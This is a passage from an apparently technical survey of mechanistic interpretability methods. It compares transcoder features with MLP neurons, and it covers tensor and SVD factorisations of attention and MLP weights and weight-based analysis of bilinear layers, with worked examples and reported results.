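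This kind of leftover randomness would barely lower standard scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs whose weights were kept at or near their random starting values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

The same researchers also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, which were active at realistically varied rates. Four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all frequently active. Neuron features are also frequently active. An unstable, barely trained feature may therefore correspond to something rare that the model represents but that training failed to capture reliably.

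Neuron initialisation starts each encoder row as the effective encoder of a randomly chosen signed neuron, with 10% noise, and starts the decoder at zero, before training as usual. In a dictionary of about 260,000 features, this raised the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%, and the equivalent share for decoders from 12% to 93%. By the stricter definition, which requires both similarities to be above 0.6, it raised the share of neuron features in a sparser dictionary from 8% to 30%. Most of the other features met the threshold for the encoder but not for the decoder.

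This version learned faster and had fewer dead features. In the sparser dictionary, its FVU was slightly worse (0.209 instead of 0.195) and its KL divergence slightly better (1.16 instead of 1.29). So two dictionaries with very different encoders can fit the layer about equally well. The number of neuron features depends partly on where training started, and Shabalin and Piotrowski accept that their weight-based definition is therefore not robust.

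### Where transcoders do better

Pruned neurons reconstruct poorly. In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the top neurons gave an FVU above 1, worse than always guessing the mean. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map to correct the pruned output, which brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders but left the FVU considerably higher than theirs. Adding a linear shortcut from the layer's input lowered the FVU further but did not improve the KL divergence.

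They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. That may well be true, but the comparison favours the neurons, because the neurons' correction was trained partly to lower the KL divergence, while the public transcoders were evaluated as released. A fair test would give the transcoders similar training. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders also produced more complete attribution graphs than neurons did, leaving less of the influence on the output to error terms.

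Neuron graphs can still be useful. In a version of Gemma 3 27B trained for conversation, researchers traced neurons downstream of a direction linked to distress and kept 41 that a language model judged relevant. Multiplying those neurons' writing vectors by −4 cut the share of conversations rated as distressed from 66% to 31% and did not change results on two general benchmarks.

A sorting test measured interpretability. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten text excerpts for each of two units and had to decide which unit a further excerpt belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. So the case for neurons as readable units holds only for their strongest activations. No human judged the excerpts systematically, and the test rewards units that are easy to tell apart, even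 though a person may not be able to state their meaning correctly.

Sparse probing turned out to be misleading on this point. On the 113 classification datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had used for SAEs, the best single neuron beat the best single transcoder feature on average in all eight models tested. Transcoders were better at detecting specific word pairs, such as "social security", so the researchers built a larger test with 1,500 word pairs, covering the first six layers. Probes on neurons still scored highly. But in Gemma 3 4B, the text that most activated the selected unit contained the word pair for 75.6% of transcoder features and for none of the neurons. A neuron can therefore separate "social security" from the near misses in a dataset even if it responds most strongly to something else.

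The size of this advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder trained with the nested Matryoshka objective matched 21.7% of the pairs, an ordinary TopK transcoder matched 2.6%, and neurons matched 0.6%.

A single prompt shows how a transcoder can combine neurons into something clearer. Asked to translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activates three relevant neurons at layer 22. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", including "ted" and "teddy". None of them means "red" alone, but few words would activate all three. A TopK transcoder had two features whose strongest activations were all on the token "red" and which did not match any single neuron. The decoder of one was approximately

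0.68 n₅₀₃₉ + 0.38 n₇₄₀₅ + 0.15 n₁₀₁₀₀ + 0.09 n₄₁₃₇,

where n₅₀₃₉ is the writing vector of the "red" and "transparent" neuron, n₇₄₀₅ that of the colour neuron, and the last two belong to neurons for similar-sounding words and for the letter R. This combination has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone.

The Gemma Scope transcoder had no such feature at that point and only reproduced the three mixed neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried to build dictionaries in which every feature is either a cluster of one neuron's activations or a combination of about four neurons. These dictionaries trained well, but they did no better than ordinary transcoders or k-means, a standard clustering method, in a test of whether a few other neurons identify each cluster. It is still unknown whether "red" is typical.

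### The addition neurons of Llama 3.1 8B

Arithmetic allows a closer comparison because researchers had already identified the neurons that perform it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers and answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 to February, rather than counting around a circle of twelve months.

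The model represents a sum n as a set of angles, 360° × n/T, for periods T of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4 = 22, the angle for period 10 is 72° past two full turns, the same as for 2, 12 or 32, so it gives the last digit. The angle for period 2 shows that the sum is even. Feucht and colleagues found the part of the stream that carries the sum by swapping it between prompts and checking that the answer changed as predicted. They then found 28 neurons in layer 18 whose writing vectors lie largely in that part. These neurons fell into groups, each active periodically and writing to the angle with the same period.

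Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same rule to select features in three transcoders for that layer and found 48 to 87 in each. In the transcoder with 87, 63 features had decoders that closely matched one of the 28 neurons, and the other 24 matched less well. The researchers subtracted the features' contributions from the layer's output and measured accuracy on addition.

| Removed from layer 18 | Accuracy |
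|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely matched features | 75.2% |
| The 24 others | No noticeable change |

Together, the features do nearly the same work as the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the fall to 30.6% to neuron features, but the results of removing each group separately do not support this. Removing the closely matched features lowers the score by 19 percentage points, removing the others barely changes it, and removing both lowers it by 64 points. Each group can probably make up for the loss of the other. If so, the 24 are not just artefacts of training, as the researchers suggest, even though only ten of them were active on the addition problems.

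In another of their case studies, on the line-counting behaviour that Gurnee and colleagues described in Claude, neuron features were again more common among the clearest examples. At layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight features most sharply tuned to a position in the line followed a single neuron's responses. Across all layers, 27 of the 142 features that passed a looser filter were neuron features.

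### Mixtures of experts and cross-layer transcoders

All 13 transcoders belong to dense models, in which every token passes through the same MLP at each layer. Many newer open models use a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, so a transcoder with 262,144 features has about two features per neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one this size, and it represented only 25.6% of the neurons, or 44% with neuron initialisation. They advise against using transcoders less than four times as wide as the layer, which in practice rules out transcoders for these models. The experts' neurons may also be more specific. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, they matched 20% of the word pairs that neurons in dense models almost never matched.

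A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers, so comparing it with the neurons of a single layer can't fully describe it. In the two public cross-layer transcoders examined, features that resembled a neuron did more of their writing at their own layer than features that didn't. Those that didn't resemble a neuron typically had over 80% of their decoders' squared length in later layers. These features could be shortcuts that the original model never takes, or they could summarise a computation that several layers carry out together and no single neuron performs.

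## Factoring weight matrices and attention heads

An attention head has no neurons like the ones Shabalin and Piotrowski compared with transcoder features in an MLP layer. Its query, key, value and output matrices do not feed a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately, so the architecture doesn't single out any directions inside the head. Researchers can factor the weights instead, but some properties of the factors come from the factoring method rather than the model.

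### What orthogonality adds

Suppose a weight matrix W is the product UV. For any invertible matrix S,

(US)(S⁻¹V) = UV = W,

so the individual columns of U have no fixed meaning, although the space they span does. To narrow the choice, one can require the factors to be sparse, non-negative or orthogonal. Orthogonality leads to the singular value decomposition (SVD),

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the vectors uᵢ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, as are the vectors vᵢ, and the singular values sᵢ are positive and in decreasing order. Each term reads along vᵢ and writes along uᵢ. If all the singular values differ, the terms are unique, apart from flipping the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ together.

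But features in superposition are not perpendicular. Suppose a matrix copies two features with directions p = (1, 0) and q = (0.6, 0.8), so that W = ppᵀ + qqᵀ, with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its singular values are 1.6 and 0.4. Its singular vectors point along p + q and p − q, so neither term of the SVD matches one of the features, even though the SVD is exact and unique.

### Singular vectors as lists of tokens

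Millidge and Black factored transformer weight matrices with the SVD and read the singular vectors as tokens. In the output matrix D of an MLP layer, each uᵢ has as many entries as a stream vector, so one can multiply it by the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens, and list the highest-scoring tokens. The matching vᵢ is a pattern across the layer's neurons. For the input matrix E, vᵢ can be read as tokens and uᵢ is the neuron pattern. Each pattern can involve thousands of neurons, so the readable directions Millidge and Black found often matched no single neuron.

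A readable list is fairly weak evidence that the direction is a unit of the model. Related words tend to have similar unembedding vectors, so a direction that promotes one will tend to promote the others. The nonlinearity in MLP layers is a further problem. ReLU activations are never negative, so a pattern vᵢ with both positive and negative entries cannot occur by itself.

The SVD also ranks terms by size, not by how much the model uses them. A term with a singular value of 10 contributes nothing if the model's activations never have a component along its vᵢ, while a term with a singular value of 1 might contribute at every token. When singular values are close together, a small change to the matrix can rotate the singular vectors a lot. The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has singular vectors along the axes, but changing both zeros to 0.01 rotates them by about 32°.

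### How a third index can fix the factors

Suppose a second matrix copies the same two features with different strengths, so that W₁ = ppᵀ + qqᵀ and W₂ = 2ppᵀ + qqᵀ. The product W₂W₁⁻¹ has rows (2, −0.75) and (0, 1), and its eigenvectors are p and q. Two matrices can therefore separate features that one alone could not, because a change of factors that preserves W₁ generally alters W₂.

Stacking the two matrices gives a third-order tensor. A CP decomposition writes such a tensor as a sum of R rank-one terms:

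Xᵢⱼₖ = Σᵣ aᵢᵣ bⱼᵣ cₖᵣ.

In the example, the first two vectors of each term are the directions that the matrices write and read. The third vector, which is (1, 2) for p and (1, 1) for q, gives the strength of the feature in each matrix.

Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey, give Kruskal's condition for when an exact CP decomposition is unique, apart from the order of the terms and the scale of the vectors within them. For each index, put the R vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix. Its k-rank is the largest k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. With N indices, the decomposition is unique if

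k₁ + k₂ + … + k_N ≥ 2R + (N − 1).

The example has two terms and three indices, and each k-rank is 2, so the condition holds with 6 ≥ 6. If W₂ were twice W₁, the third vectors would be parallel, so their k-rank would be 1 and the sum would be 5. The features would again be inseparable. For an ordinary matrix, the right side is 2R + 1, but the two k-ranks sum to at most 2R, so the condition never holds. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a single rank-one matrix is unique without meeting it.

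Trained weights won't match a short sum exactly, and approximation is harder. Finding the smallest exact number of terms is NP-hard, and for a fixed number of terms there may be no best approximation. For instance, if a and b are independent vectors and ∘ is the outer product,

n (a + b/n)∘(a + b/n)∘(a + b/n) − n a∘a∘a

approaches a∘a∘b + a∘b∘a + b∘a∘a as n grows. Two terms can therefore come arbitrarily close to a tensor that needs three, but only by becoming huge and nearly cancelling. Neither would be a sensible part to interpret.

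A Tucker decomposition is more flexible:

Xᵢⱼₖ = Σ G_αβγ A_iα B_jβ C_kγ, summed over α, β and γ.

The core G has a number for every combination of columns from A, B and C, so one reading direction can combine with several writing directions. CP is the special case in which only the entries with α = β = γ are nonzero. With a general core, as with UV, one can multiply A by an invertible matrix and compensate in the core without changing the tensor. Tucker factors can therefore identify a subspace, such as the part of the stream that a group of heads reads, but they can't give each column its own meaning. Tarasov and colleagues favour CP for interpreting the factors themselves for this reason.

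Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025), in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, suggest that when a layer's weights are factored into a chain of small tensors, the internal indices linking the tensors could serve as channels for features. However, they note that inserting XX⁻¹ (a matrix times its inverse) at any link leaves the layer's weights unchanged. This changes what each channel carries, so a researcher would still need a reason to prefer one factorization over another.

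### Two products describe an attention head

Let y be the stream vector at the current position and x the vector at a position it might attend to. If the head has dimension n, the score is

(W_K x)·(W_Q y) / √n = xᵀLy / √n, where L = W_KᵀW_Q.

This is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in x when y is fixed and linear in y when x is fixed. Softmax turns the scores into weights αⱼ, and the head's output is

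Σⱼ αⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ.

The query-key matrix L determines where the head attends, and the output-value matrix W_O W_V determines what it copies from there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* analysed heads using these two products.

The products are better to study than the four separate matrices. Replacing W_Q with SW_Q and W_K with (S⁻¹)ᵀW_K leaves L unchanged, so individual rows of W_Q have no fixed meaning. W_V and W_O can also be changed without changing their product, using a different S.

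Many current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions. The score becomes (W_K x)·(RᵈW_Q y)/√n, where d is the distance between the positions and R is a fixed rotation. The head therefore has a different bilinear form for each distance, and S must commute with R, which leaves much less freedom in choosing S.

### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

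Any query-key matrix L is the sum of a symmetric part S = (L + Lᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part T = (L − Lᵀ)/2. Swapping the two input vectors leaves the score from S unchanged and reverses the sign of the score from T. For example, if L = uvᵀ, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, the head attends from v to u but not from u to v. S and T each contribute ½ to the score from v to u, but T contributes −½ to the score from u to v, which cancels the ½ from S. When a vector attends to a copy of itself, T contributes nothing, so the score depends only on S. Positive eigenvalues of S therefore favour attention to similar content, and negative eigenvalues discourage it.

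O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, examined all 9,512 heads in 14 models, including GPT-2 and Mistral Small 24B. In every head, S had exactly 2n nonzero eigenvalues, half of them negative. O'Desky proved that this follows from how heads are built. One can see why from the identity

(W_K x)·(W_Q x) = ¼‖(W_K + W_Q)x‖² − ¼‖(W_K − W_Q)x‖².

Each squared length is a sum of n squares, so there are n positive and n negative squares. If all the rows of W_K and W_Q are linearly independent, none of these squares cancel, and S has n positive and n negative eigenvalues.

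The result corrects an earlier interpretation of one GPT-2 head. Migliarini had found that 33 of the head's 64 largest eigenvalues were negative and suggested that negative eigenvalues caused its "self-suppressing" behaviour. Since every head has as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, the presence of negative eigenvalues can't explain what is special about this head, though their sizes might.

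Training does affect the sizes. In a random head, S accounts for about half of L's squared size on average. In the trained models, between 76% and 99% of heads were above this baseline. O'Desky also sorted the positive and negative eigenvalues separately by size and compared the two lists. A head counts as balanced if the squared difference between the lists is at most 2% of S's squared size.

| Model | Positive eigenvalues dominate | Balanced | Negative eigenvalues dominate |
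|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36.8% | 34.0% | 29.2% |
| OPT-350M | 78.9% | 20.8% | 0.3% |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 23.2% | 55.2% | 21.6% |
| Pythia-70M | 18.8% | 50.0% | 31.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 36.8% | 53.8% | 9.5% |
| All 14 models | 57.4% | 28.5% | 14.1% |

The differences between models are large, and O'Desky does not explain them. For Pythia and Mistral, which use RoPE, the figures describe only the bilinear form at distance zero.

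These summaries are also a poor guide to how many separate rules a head contains. O'Desky divided each head's squared size into the antisymmetric part, the matched eigenvalues and any positive or negative excess. In 13 of the 14 models, these proportions clustered near those of rank-one matrices, even though the heads were far from rank one. Their participation ratio, which is 1 for a rank-one matrix and n for one with n equal singular values, had a median of 48.5 in heads with n between 64 and 128. So a few singular vectors would rarely describe a head's attention pattern well, and many of the singular values are probably close enough together to make the vectors unstable. O'Desky acknowledges that the measures do not identify what a head computes.

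### Stacked weights

Heads in the same layer might share directions, which suggests factoring them together. *TensorLLM* (2025) stacks each head's query, key, value and transposed output matrices into a third-order tensor. It then fits a Tucker decomposition to each head in a layer, with the same factor matrices for all of them:

X_h ≈ G_h ×₁ A ×₂ B ×₃ C.

Here ×ₖ means multiplication along index k. All heads share A, B and C, and only the core G_h differs. *TensorLLM* reports that this compresses the attention weights and improves reasoning, and interprets the shared structure as a way to remove noise.

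Tarasov and colleagues calculate the savings for LeSTD, a related method that also removes small entries from the core. With their example settings, one attention layer of LLaMA-3-8B shrinks from about 42 million parameters to 6.6 million, of which 5.2 million are in the factors for the stream's coordinates. These counts don't measure how well the compressed model performs.

Good compression would show that the heads' weights are redundant, but not that the shared factors are parts of the model's computation. Doubling W_Q and halving W_K leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but changes the stacked tensor, so a decomposition that minimises squared error will fit W_Q more closely at the expense of W_K. The stack also gives W_Q and W_V a common index for the head's internal coordinates, although the model never compares the two sets. Even a CP decomposition that met Kruskal's condition would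 be unique only for one arbitrary choice of scale and coordinates.

Tarasov and colleagues make a similar distinction for MLP layers. One can stack the gate, input and output matrices of an ordinary gated layer, but the forward pass doesn't use the index that identifies each matrix, and the stack has "no multilinear operator meaning". By contrast, a bilinear layer applies its third-order tensor directly to two copies of the input. Tarasov and colleagues also distinguish tensors whose indices have a meaning, such as head or layer, from tensors made by reshaping. For example, splitting a stream of 4,096 coordinates into an 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 array groups coordinates by their position in memory. A stack of heads has meaningful indices, but interpreting it also requires checking whether the model ever applies the tensor.

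According to the survey, interpretability is the least developed use of tensors apart from tokenization, for which it found no work. It covers a graphical notation for drawing transformer circuits and three more substantial approaches. One trains models with bilinear layers. Another, PolySAE, adds products of features to a sparse autoencoder's decoder so that the autoencoder can represent a compound concept separately from its parts. The third rewrites an existing transformer as a tensor.

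### A whole transformer as one tensor

Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, start from the observation that attention mixes positions while an MLP layer mixes coordinates. A description of both needs four indices: the position and coordinate of the output, and the position and coordinate of the input. For one attention head, with attention weights Aᵢⱼ and output-value matrix M = W_O W_V, the entries are

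T[i, a; j, b] = Aᵢⱼ Mₐᵦ.

This is how much coordinate b at position j contributes to coordinate a at position i. If the output of one head passes through a second, the combined tensor has attention matrix A₂A₁ and output-value matrix M₂M₁. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* used such tensors for two-layer models without MLPs.

To include the other components, Atad and colleagues fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for a particular input, as in an attribution graph. In the MLP layers, they rewrite φ(z) as (φ(z)/z)·z and hold the ratio constant. The residual connection adds an identity tensor. Multiplying the layers' tensors gives one tensor for the whole model. This tensor, plus a constant term from the biases, reproduces the model's output exactly on that input.

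A different input gives a different tensor, and even small changes to the input expose the approximations. For the activation function Swish, the ratio φ(z)/z at z = 1 is 0.73, but the true slope there is 0.93. The tensor also keeps the attention weights fixed, so it misses any effect of the change on where the heads attend. Atad and colleagues prove a bound on the error when an input X changes by ε:

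error ≤ ‖T‖‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖,

where F is the model. This guarantee is weak. Predicting that the output does not change at all would have an error equal to the second term alone, so the bound doesn't show that the tensor does any better than that.

In one experiment, the researchers used the tensor to rank input tokens by importance, masked up to 30% of them in that order and measured how much the final representation changed. A larger change suggests a better ranking. They compared the tensor with eight ways of combining attention matrices across heads and layers. On BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, the better version of the tensor scored 0.158, while all the alternatives scored below 0.09.

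On models that predict the next token, the advantage mostly disappeared. For Pythia-1B, the best tensor score was 3.708, equal to that of a simple average of attention matrices adjusted for the value vectors, residual connections and normalisation. For Phi-1.5, that average scored higher than the tensor (0.934 compared with 0.892). Atad and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction depends mainly on nearby tokens, which would make the test less informative. The tensor did better on a small Gemma 3 model, but this model had been trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

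The second experiment tested whether an average tensor can represent a relation, such as the one between an occupation and a workplace. The researchers averaged the tensors from three examples and applied the result to new subjects. On most relations, the average tensor matched Pythia-1B's top answer more often than an earlier linear method did. On some, such as occupation and typical age, both methods were close to guessing. The comparison used input embeddings, whereas the earlier method was designed for vectors from middle layers. The researchers also kept only test cases where the correct answer was among the model's top 20 predictions.

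The tensor also does not divide the computation into parts. With 128 tokens and a stream of 2,048 coordinates, it has about 69 billion entries. Atad and colleagues compute only the slice for one output position. In the masking test, they also reduce each block of coordinates to a single number per pair of tokens, which shows which tokens matter but not which features carry the information. One could factor the tensor further, but the factors would describe only one input. A tensor that holds for every input requires a layer without input-dependent gates or ratios. Most deployed models have such gates, so researchers have to train bilinear models from scratch.

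## Bilinear layers, whose weights form an exact tensor

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, had already identified the ratio φ(z)/z, which TensorLens fixes for each input, as the obstacle to understanding an MLP layer from its weights. For a ReLU neuron, the ratio is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. If the ratios were known, the layer would be a plain matrix multiplication. But in general we can find them only by running the layer, which is the computation we were trying to understand from the weights.

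A bilinear layer replaces the ratio with a second linear reading of the input:

output = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)),

where L and R hold the two sets of reading weights of a gated layer without σ, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The layer is still nonlinear, since doubling x quadruples the output, but a fixed tensor describes it for every input.

### Interactions between pairs of features

Suppose x is a sum of three features, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃. When a neuron multiplies two linear functions of x, the result is a sum of products fᵢfⱼ, each with a coefficient that depends only on the weights and the two directions. Three of the terms are for pairs of different features, and three are for squares of single features. A researcher can study each term separately and add them up to get the neuron's output.

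ReLU layers don't allow this. If three features are each either 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ − 2) is active only when all three are present. No sum of terms for single features and pairs can do the same, because a sum that is zero for every smaller combination is also zero for all three. So a bilinear layer is easier to analyse partly because it can compute less. Detecting three features together takes two bilinear layers.

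Sharkey used this property to add MLP layers to the analysis in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In a one-layer transformer, multiplying the MLP's input by itself gives terms for the embedding with itself, the embedding with each head, and each head with every other head. The attention patterns still come from softmax, but everything else is explicit in the model's weights.

He also hoped, more speculatively, that if a model represents far more features than anyone could list, researchers might instead learn how its layers build them from a smaller set. Similarly, one can understand a program without listing everything it could output.

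### From the tensor to signed detectors

Multiplying out the formula gives, for coordinate a of the output,

outputₐ = Σᵢⱼ Tₐᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ, where Tₐᵢⱼ = Σₕ Dₐₕ Lₕᵢ Rₕⱼ.

The sum over neurons h is a CP decomposition of the tensor T. For a stream of 512 coordinates, T has about 134 million entries, whereas a layer with 2,048 neurons has about 3 million weights. Researchers therefore usually work with one slice or combination of slices at a time.

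*Weight-based Decomposition* introduced a way to do this, and Pearce and colleagues, in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, developed it further. They start by choosing an output direction u, such as the unembedding vector of a class or token. Combining the slices of T with the entries of u as weights gives a single matrix Q, called an interaction matrix, and

u·output = xᵀQx.

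They then keep only the symmetric part of Q, (Q + Qᵀ)/2, because both input vectors are x and the antisymmetric part contributes nothing. Two layers with different weights but the same symmetric parts therefore compute the same function. In an attention head, the antisymmetric part matters because the head compares two different vectors.

A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λᵢ and perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ, which turn the formula into

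u·output = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + ….

Each term squares the input's dot product with vᵢ, so it responds equally to the pattern vᵢ and to its negative. The sign of λᵢ determines whether the response raises or lowers the output along u. The sum of all the terms is exact. Keeping only the terms whose eigenvalues are largest in magnitude gives the closest approximation to Q with that many terms, though not necessarily the best prediction on real inputs.

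For example, suppose a layer has one neuron, which multiplies x₁ by x₂ and writes 4 times the product along u. The symmetric part of Q has zeros on the diagonal and 2 in the other two places. Its eigenvalues are 2 and −2, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so

4x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)².

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Positive term | Negative term | Output along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
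| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −4 | −4 |

The two effective encoders of each gated neuron came from the same identity. The identity also shows a drawback of eigenvectors. If x₁ and x₂ are meaningful features, the neuron is most simply described as multiplying them, but each eigenvector mixes the two.

If no output direction is known in advance, one can flatten the two input indices of T into one and apply the SVD to the resulting matrix. Each term pairs an output direction with an interaction matrix, which one can split into eigenvectors as before. On a classifier of handwritten digits, the most important output direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one, mainly 5. Pearce and colleagues did not find the results much more interpretable than those from starting with the output directions for the ten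 digits.

### Image classifiers

Most of the image experiments used networks with a single bilinear layer, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Each class has its own output direction, and the embedding weights turn each eigenvector into a picture. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors respond to signs of another digit, such as an upward curve at the top right. In the clothing model, the top eigenvectors detect edges, including the gap between trouser legs.

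People can see patterns in almost any picture, so the numerical results matter more. Across training runs, the top eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The eigenvectors are much more stable than the features of large SAEs, but recognising digits is also a much simpler task than modelling language.

The networks have few important eigenvectors partly because of how they were trained. Weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero during training, shrinks the many small eigenvalues. Adding random noise to the images changes the eigenvectors. Without noise, some of the top eigenvectors have large values at stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting that a researcher can detect from the weights alone.

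One public interpretability challenge with a known answer was to work out how a network sorted MNIST images into "true" and "false". The hidden rule was that an image is true if it closely resembles a particular picture of a 1, or that picture with light and dark reversed. Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to the original network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. One eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and its eigenvector matched the target picture. A squared detector suits this rule unusually well because it responds to both a pattern and its negative.

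They also used the weights to make adversarial masks, patterns that cause misclassification when added to an image. Adding an eigenvector for the digit 3 directly could also activate overlapping eigenvectors, so for each eigenvector they calculated a mask that activates it but none of the other top positive eigenvectors in the set. Masks for 3 lowered accuracy more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and made the network misclassify more images as 3. In a network trained without noise, a mask worked even when confined to edge pixels active in fewer than 1% of images. Making the masks required no training and no runs of the network. Their success is good evidence that the eigenvectors describe what the network uses.

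### A circuit for "not"

Language models are harder because a middle layer has no list of classes to supply output directions. Pearce and colleagues trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of the MLP layers in a six-layer bilinear transformer with 33 million parameters, which they had trained on simple children's stories. If two input features have decoder directions p and q, and an output feature has encoder direction e, the tensor gives the strength of their interaction:

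Σ eₐ Tₐᵢⱼ pᵢ qⱼ, summed over a, i and j.

This number depends on the layer's weights and the SAEs' directions, but not on any particular text.

In one layer, two output features are active on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One promotes words such as "good" and "safe", and the other promotes words such as "bad" and "hurt". Their decoder directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

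The feature that promotes "good" behaves much like the product in the table. Let x₁ be the strength of the negation and x₂ the strength of input features that promote negative words. Either alone has little effect on the output feature, but together they activate it strongly. If the story would otherwise continue with "bad" and the word "not" appears, the layer promotes "good", as in "he was not good". An input feature that promotes positive words has the opposite sign, as in the last row of the table.

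The eigenvalues also fit this pattern, with one large positive value (0.62) and one large negative value (−0.66). A calculation using only their two eigenvectors correlated with the feature's activation at 0.66, or 0.76 on tokens where the feature was active.

Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit. They compared predicted activations with real ones but did not remove the circuit to see whether the model's text changed. The example shows that one can read a multiplication of meaningful features from a language model's weights, but it does not show how often this works.

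A broader test covered the output features of three models, the largest with 335 million parameters, at about two thirds of their depth. On tokens where a feature was active, a single eigenvector predicted its activation with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. If the two eigenvalues have opposite signs, the approximation is a product of two linear functions of the input, which one bilinear neuron could compute. These approximations capture much of how the features vary, though a correlation of 0.75 still leaves 44% of the variance unexplained.

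The result depends heavily on the SAE. The researchers trained five SAEs on one layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. Between the shortest and longest runs, the average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the SAE's normalised reconstruction error only fell from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer was the same throughout, so low rank depends on the SAE as well as the layer. Encouragingly, longer training seems to find features that the layer computes more simply, even though reconstruction error, the usual measure of fit, barely changes. The tensor could therefore be used to check dictionaries.

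SAEs, however, bring back the dependence on data that a weight-based method was meant to avoid. Pearce and colleagues also warn that eigenvectors may not be monosemantic because they must be perpendicular, especially when many of them matter. They suggest applying sparse dictionary learning to the tensor, which would remove that requirement.

### Stacking bilinear layers

Two bilinear layers in a row compute products of up to four input coordinates, and three layers compute products of up to eight. The stack is therefore still a tensor, but a huge one. With three layers and 256 input coordinates, the tensor for a single output has 256⁸ entries, about 2 × 10¹⁹. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) show how to analyse such a stack, which they call a χ-net, without building the full tensor.

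The method starts at the input and rewrites each layer's tensor so that its rows are perpendicular and have length one. It moves whatever this removes into the next layer, so the network's output does not change. The method then works back from the output. At each hidden layer, it computes a matrix that measures how strongly each direction contributes to the tensor of the whole network, finds its eigenvectors, and drops those with the smallest eigenvalues.

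This method can reveal structure that the SVD of each layer misses, because a direction may be large in one layer's weights but have little effect after later layers. Dooms and colleagues tested it on a three-layer network that recognises digits in photographs of house numbers. Dropping about 70% of the dimensions did not reduce accuracy. At four points in the network, the SVD gave an effective number of dimensions between 83 and 229, while the new method gave 2 to 13.

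The lowest of these numbers depend on a constant 1 added to each layer's input, which lets the layer also compute linear functions. Products with this constant make up about 90% of the size of the first two layers' interaction matrices, so these layers mainly add patterns together. Without the constant, there are about 14 effective dimensions everywhere, which is still far below the SVD's figures. The remaining multiplications matter a great deal, since a purely linear model gets only 23% of the digits right, compared with about 85% for this network.

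Because the early layers are nearly linear, the researchers could trace eigenvectors from the last layer back to pixels and obtain recognisable digits. This may not work in a deeper network whose early layers are less linear. Memory is another obstacle, because the tensor's size grows with the cube of the layer's width. At a width of 4,096, one layer's tensor has about 69 billion entries.

Symmetrization also extends to stacks of bilinear layers. If a network uses n copies of its input, the order of the copies doesn't matter, so one can average the tensor over all orders. Two such networks compute the same function exactly when their averaged tensors are equal. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to compare networks by their weights, with a measure called tensor similarity.

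### Attention without softmax

To treat a whole transformer this way, one also has to replace softmax, which uses exponentials and a division. Bilinear attention gives each head two sets of queries and keys and multiplies their scores:

weight from position i to position j = (q₁ᵢ·k₁ⱼ)(q₂ᵢ·k₂ⱼ).

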